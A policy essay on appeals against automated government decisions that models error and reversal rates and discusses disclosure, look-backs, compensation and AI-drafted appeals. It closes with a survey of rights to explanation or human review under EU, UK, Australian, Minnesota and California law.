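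Wrongly taking away a family's rent money, though, usually does much more harm than paying the same sum to somebody who isn't entitled to it. In the last row, appeals still do more good than harm if a wrong decision against someone is more than 2.2 times as bad as a mistaken reversal. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. At that ten-to-one ratio, this appeal body would be worth keeping until the system's error rate fell to about 0.02%.

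The trade-off is less favorable when a mistaken reversal harms someone who had no part in the appeal, as when an appeal body returns a child to a violent parent or a license to a dangerous driver.

### More accurate appeals

One fix that adds little work is to have a second person check every reversal. In the last row of the table, that means rechecking 869 of 30,270 cases. If the second reviewer is as skilled as the first and makes independent mistakes, about 243 justified reversals and only 12 mistaken ones remain. But 27 wronged people lose a remedy they had already won, so they should be able to appeal again with new evidence.

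Giving appellants the data and logs behind a decision would help them without making it harder to appeal. Suppose again that 60% of people with a justified appeal have strong evidence, compared with 0.3% of the others. When the system is wrong 0.1% of the time, an appeal body that reversed decisions only on such evidence would fix 180 errors and create about 90. If disclosure raised the 60% to 90%, the body would fix 270 errors and still create only about 90. Once an agency has a way to release the records, each extra request should cost little. The agency may need to withhold some fraud indicators that would help people cheat, but it would rarely need to withhold a claimant's own payslips. The Horizon case strongly supports disclosure, since Fujitsu's error log could have helped sub-postmasters whom courts instead convicted.

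A reviewer can also decide the case afresh before seeing the computer's decision, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. At an hour per appeal, the 30,270 appeals in the last row would take about 30,000 hours, or 112 hours for each error fixed. That is less than a sixth of the 200,000 hours an agency saves if it no longer spends 12 minutes on each of a million decisions.

A bigger drawback of putting the burden of proof on the operator is that it can overturn more correct decisions. Suppose it raises the share of justified appeals that succeed from 90% to 97%, but also raises the share of unjustified appeals that succeed from 2% to 6%. When the system is wrong 0.1% of the time, this helps 21 more wronged people and overturns about 1,200 more correct decisions. A narrower duty would require the operator to produce the records that support the particular decision, and to lose the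 appeal if it has none. An agency could not meet that duty by citing its average accuracy. The duty would also put the work on whoever can do it most easily. When HM Revenue & Customs checked its own payroll records, it restored child benefit to more than 5,000 families without asking them for anything.

Independent reviewers cost more than an agency's own staff, who know the rules and already have the files. But staff may want to protect the agency's reputation or savings target, as the Post Office did when it investigated shortfalls reported by its own accounting system. The Medicare Advantage figures offer some indirect support for using independent reviewers. If KFF's explanation is right, insurers reverse denials partly to keep outside reviewers from seeing them, so independent review may help even people whose cases never reach it.

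### Limiting the harm

Even a good appeal takes time, and the person has to manage financially until it is decided. Pausing the collection of a disputed debt costs an agency little, because it can collect the money later with interest. Continuing a disputed payment costs more, because the agency may never get the money back.

Suppose the payment is $500 a month, an appeal takes a month, and the office keeps paying everyone who appeals. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, the office pays about $950 to people who aren't entitled to it for each wronged person it protects. If the system is wrong 0.1% of the time, that figure rises to about $50,000, but deciding appeals in three days would cut it to $5,000. An agency with an accurate system therefore has good reason to decide appeals quickly. It could reserve longer periods of continued payment for people who would otherwise lose their home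 or go without medical treatment.

After one person proves a fault, an agency can search its past decisions for the same fault. This look-back can let a single appeal correct many errors. With the appeal rates above, each wronged person has a 27% chance of getting her decision corrected. If a fault affects ten people who decide independently whether to appeal, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them succeeds. An agency that then found the other nine would correct nearly all such errors instead of about a quarter. A look-back doesn't help someone whose error is unique, and it requires the agency to work out what went wrong instead of just paying the appellant. Australian tribunals rejected income averaging about 29 times while Robodebt carried on, so even one proper look-back could have spared hundreds of thousands of people.

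Look-backs also change which appeals are worth hearing. Shavell points out that a reversal can benefit society in ways that don't matter to the appellant. A woman disputing $300 may reasonably give up if the appeal would take her two days. But if her appeal led to a look-back that corrected the same fault for 100 other people, it would be worth much more than $300, and the agency should be willing to pay for her time or her lawyer.

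Compensating people for wrong decisions costs less as errors become rarer. At $5,000 for each successful appeal, the appeal body in the table would pay about $70 million when the system is wrong 5% of the time and $4.3 million when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. But about $3 million of the smaller sum would go to people whose original decisions were correct. An agency could reduce that waste by paying only for losses that people can document.

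Britain's payments to sub-postmasters show how expensive late correction can be. *Government responds to Horizon Inquiry report recommendations*, published by the UK government in October 2025, reports that victims had received more than £993 million in the previous 15 months. Some had accepted fixed sums, which are quick to pay but can be too low. The government promised to fund legal advice for these victims and to let them ask an independent person for permission to appeal, a step much like Shavell's preliminary look.

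### AI help for appellants

A chatbot can read a decision letter, find the relevant rule and draft an appeal in minutes. This could help most with errors that now go unchallenged, because many people who could win an appeal never start one. But if it makes appealing effortless for everybody, an appeal will no longer be much evidence that the decision was wrong.

Suppose a system makes a million decisions and gets 0.1% of them wrong. If AI help raises the share of wronged people who appeal from 30% to 60%, and the share of other people who appeal from 3% to 30%, the number of appeals rises from about 30,000 to 300,000. The appeal body then fixes 540 errors instead of 270, but it creates about 6,000 new ones. If each appeal takes an hour, the appeals take more time in total than spending 12 minutes checking each of the million original decisions.

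A fee would discourage weak appeals, and Shavell considers fees useful in principle but sees substantial practical obstacles. For welfare claimants, the main obstacle is that someone who has just lost her income may not be able to pay. A better filter would be an assistant that examined the claimant's records before drafting an appeal. It could ask whether she had ever worked for the employer named in her file, and tell her if the decision looked right. If 60% of wronged people then appealed, and still only 3% of people whose decisions were correct, the appeal body would fix 540 errors and create no more new ones than before.

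Agencies could also use AI to sort appeals. An AI that resembles the original system may repeat its mistakes, so an agency should let it grant clearly valid appeals or move them to the front of the line, but not reject any. People would still have to hear the remaining cases, and too many appeals could overwhelm them.

### Which rights are in force

People's legal rights to an explanation or a human review vary widely, and several depend on whether a computer made the decision alone.

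Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, generally prohibits computers from making decisions alone when those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person affected can demand human involvement and contest the decision. The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling extended the article to credit scores that lenders rely on heavily. The European Commission has proposed rewriting the article so that it is no longer a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states left the change out.

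Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision about them. It applies even if a human made the final decision, but it gives no right to a new decision. It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. The July 2026 amendments that postponed the human oversight duty to December 2027 apply to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which started to apply in August 2026. But the rule that defines which systems are high-risk is in one of the delayed sections, so a company could argue that the right covers nothing yet.

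The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22 with a looser rule, in force since February 2026. Organizations can now let a computer alone make most of their important decisions about people, with tighter limits when the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. The organization must tell the person about the decision, hear her side, let her contest it and have a human intervene if she asks.

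Australia replaced its main administrative tribunal in October 2024. The new one has a panel for cases that raise significant issues, which could make it harder for an agency to continue a practice after losing the same argument 29 times. From December 10, 2026, privacy policies must also disclose the use of computer programs in decisions that significantly affect people. People will be able to learn from these policies that a system exists, but not what it did in their own cases.

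In the United States, Minnesota's privacy law gives consumers unusually practical rights. Since July 2025, they have been able to question the result of automated profiling, learn the reason for it and see the data behind it. If the data were wrong, they can have them corrected and get a new decision. In California, businesses that use automated tools for significant decisions must, by January 1, 2027, generally offer consumers either a way to opt out of the tool or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Neither law covers state agencies, so a worker falsely accused by a system like MiDAS would have to rely on other law, such as the constitutional right to due process.

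| Law | What people can get | Main limit | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Human intervention and a chance to contest | Decisions made by a computer alone | Since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation | High-risk systems only, with no new decision | Arguably since August 2026, clearly from December 2027 |
| UK data law of 2025 | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest | Decisions without meaningful human involvement | Since February 2026 |
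| Australian privacy law | General notice that an organization uses such programs | No explanation of individual decisions | From December 10, 2026 |
| Minnesota privacy law | Reasons, corrected data and a new decision | Businesses only | Since July 2025 |
| California privacy rules | An opt-out or a human appeal | Businesses only, and tools that largely replace human judgment | Compliance due January 1, 2027 |

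Some rights to human review cover only decisions made by a computer alone, so a claimant may lose hers if an agency has a caseworker approve every output. When the computer is very accurate, the caseworker is likely to catch few errors because he hardly ever sees one. British law tries to close this gap by requiring the human involvement to be "meaningful", and regulators could test whether it is by planting errors. Lawmakers could also give the right to a fresh decision to anyone whose case relied substantially on a computer's output, whether or not somebody approved it.
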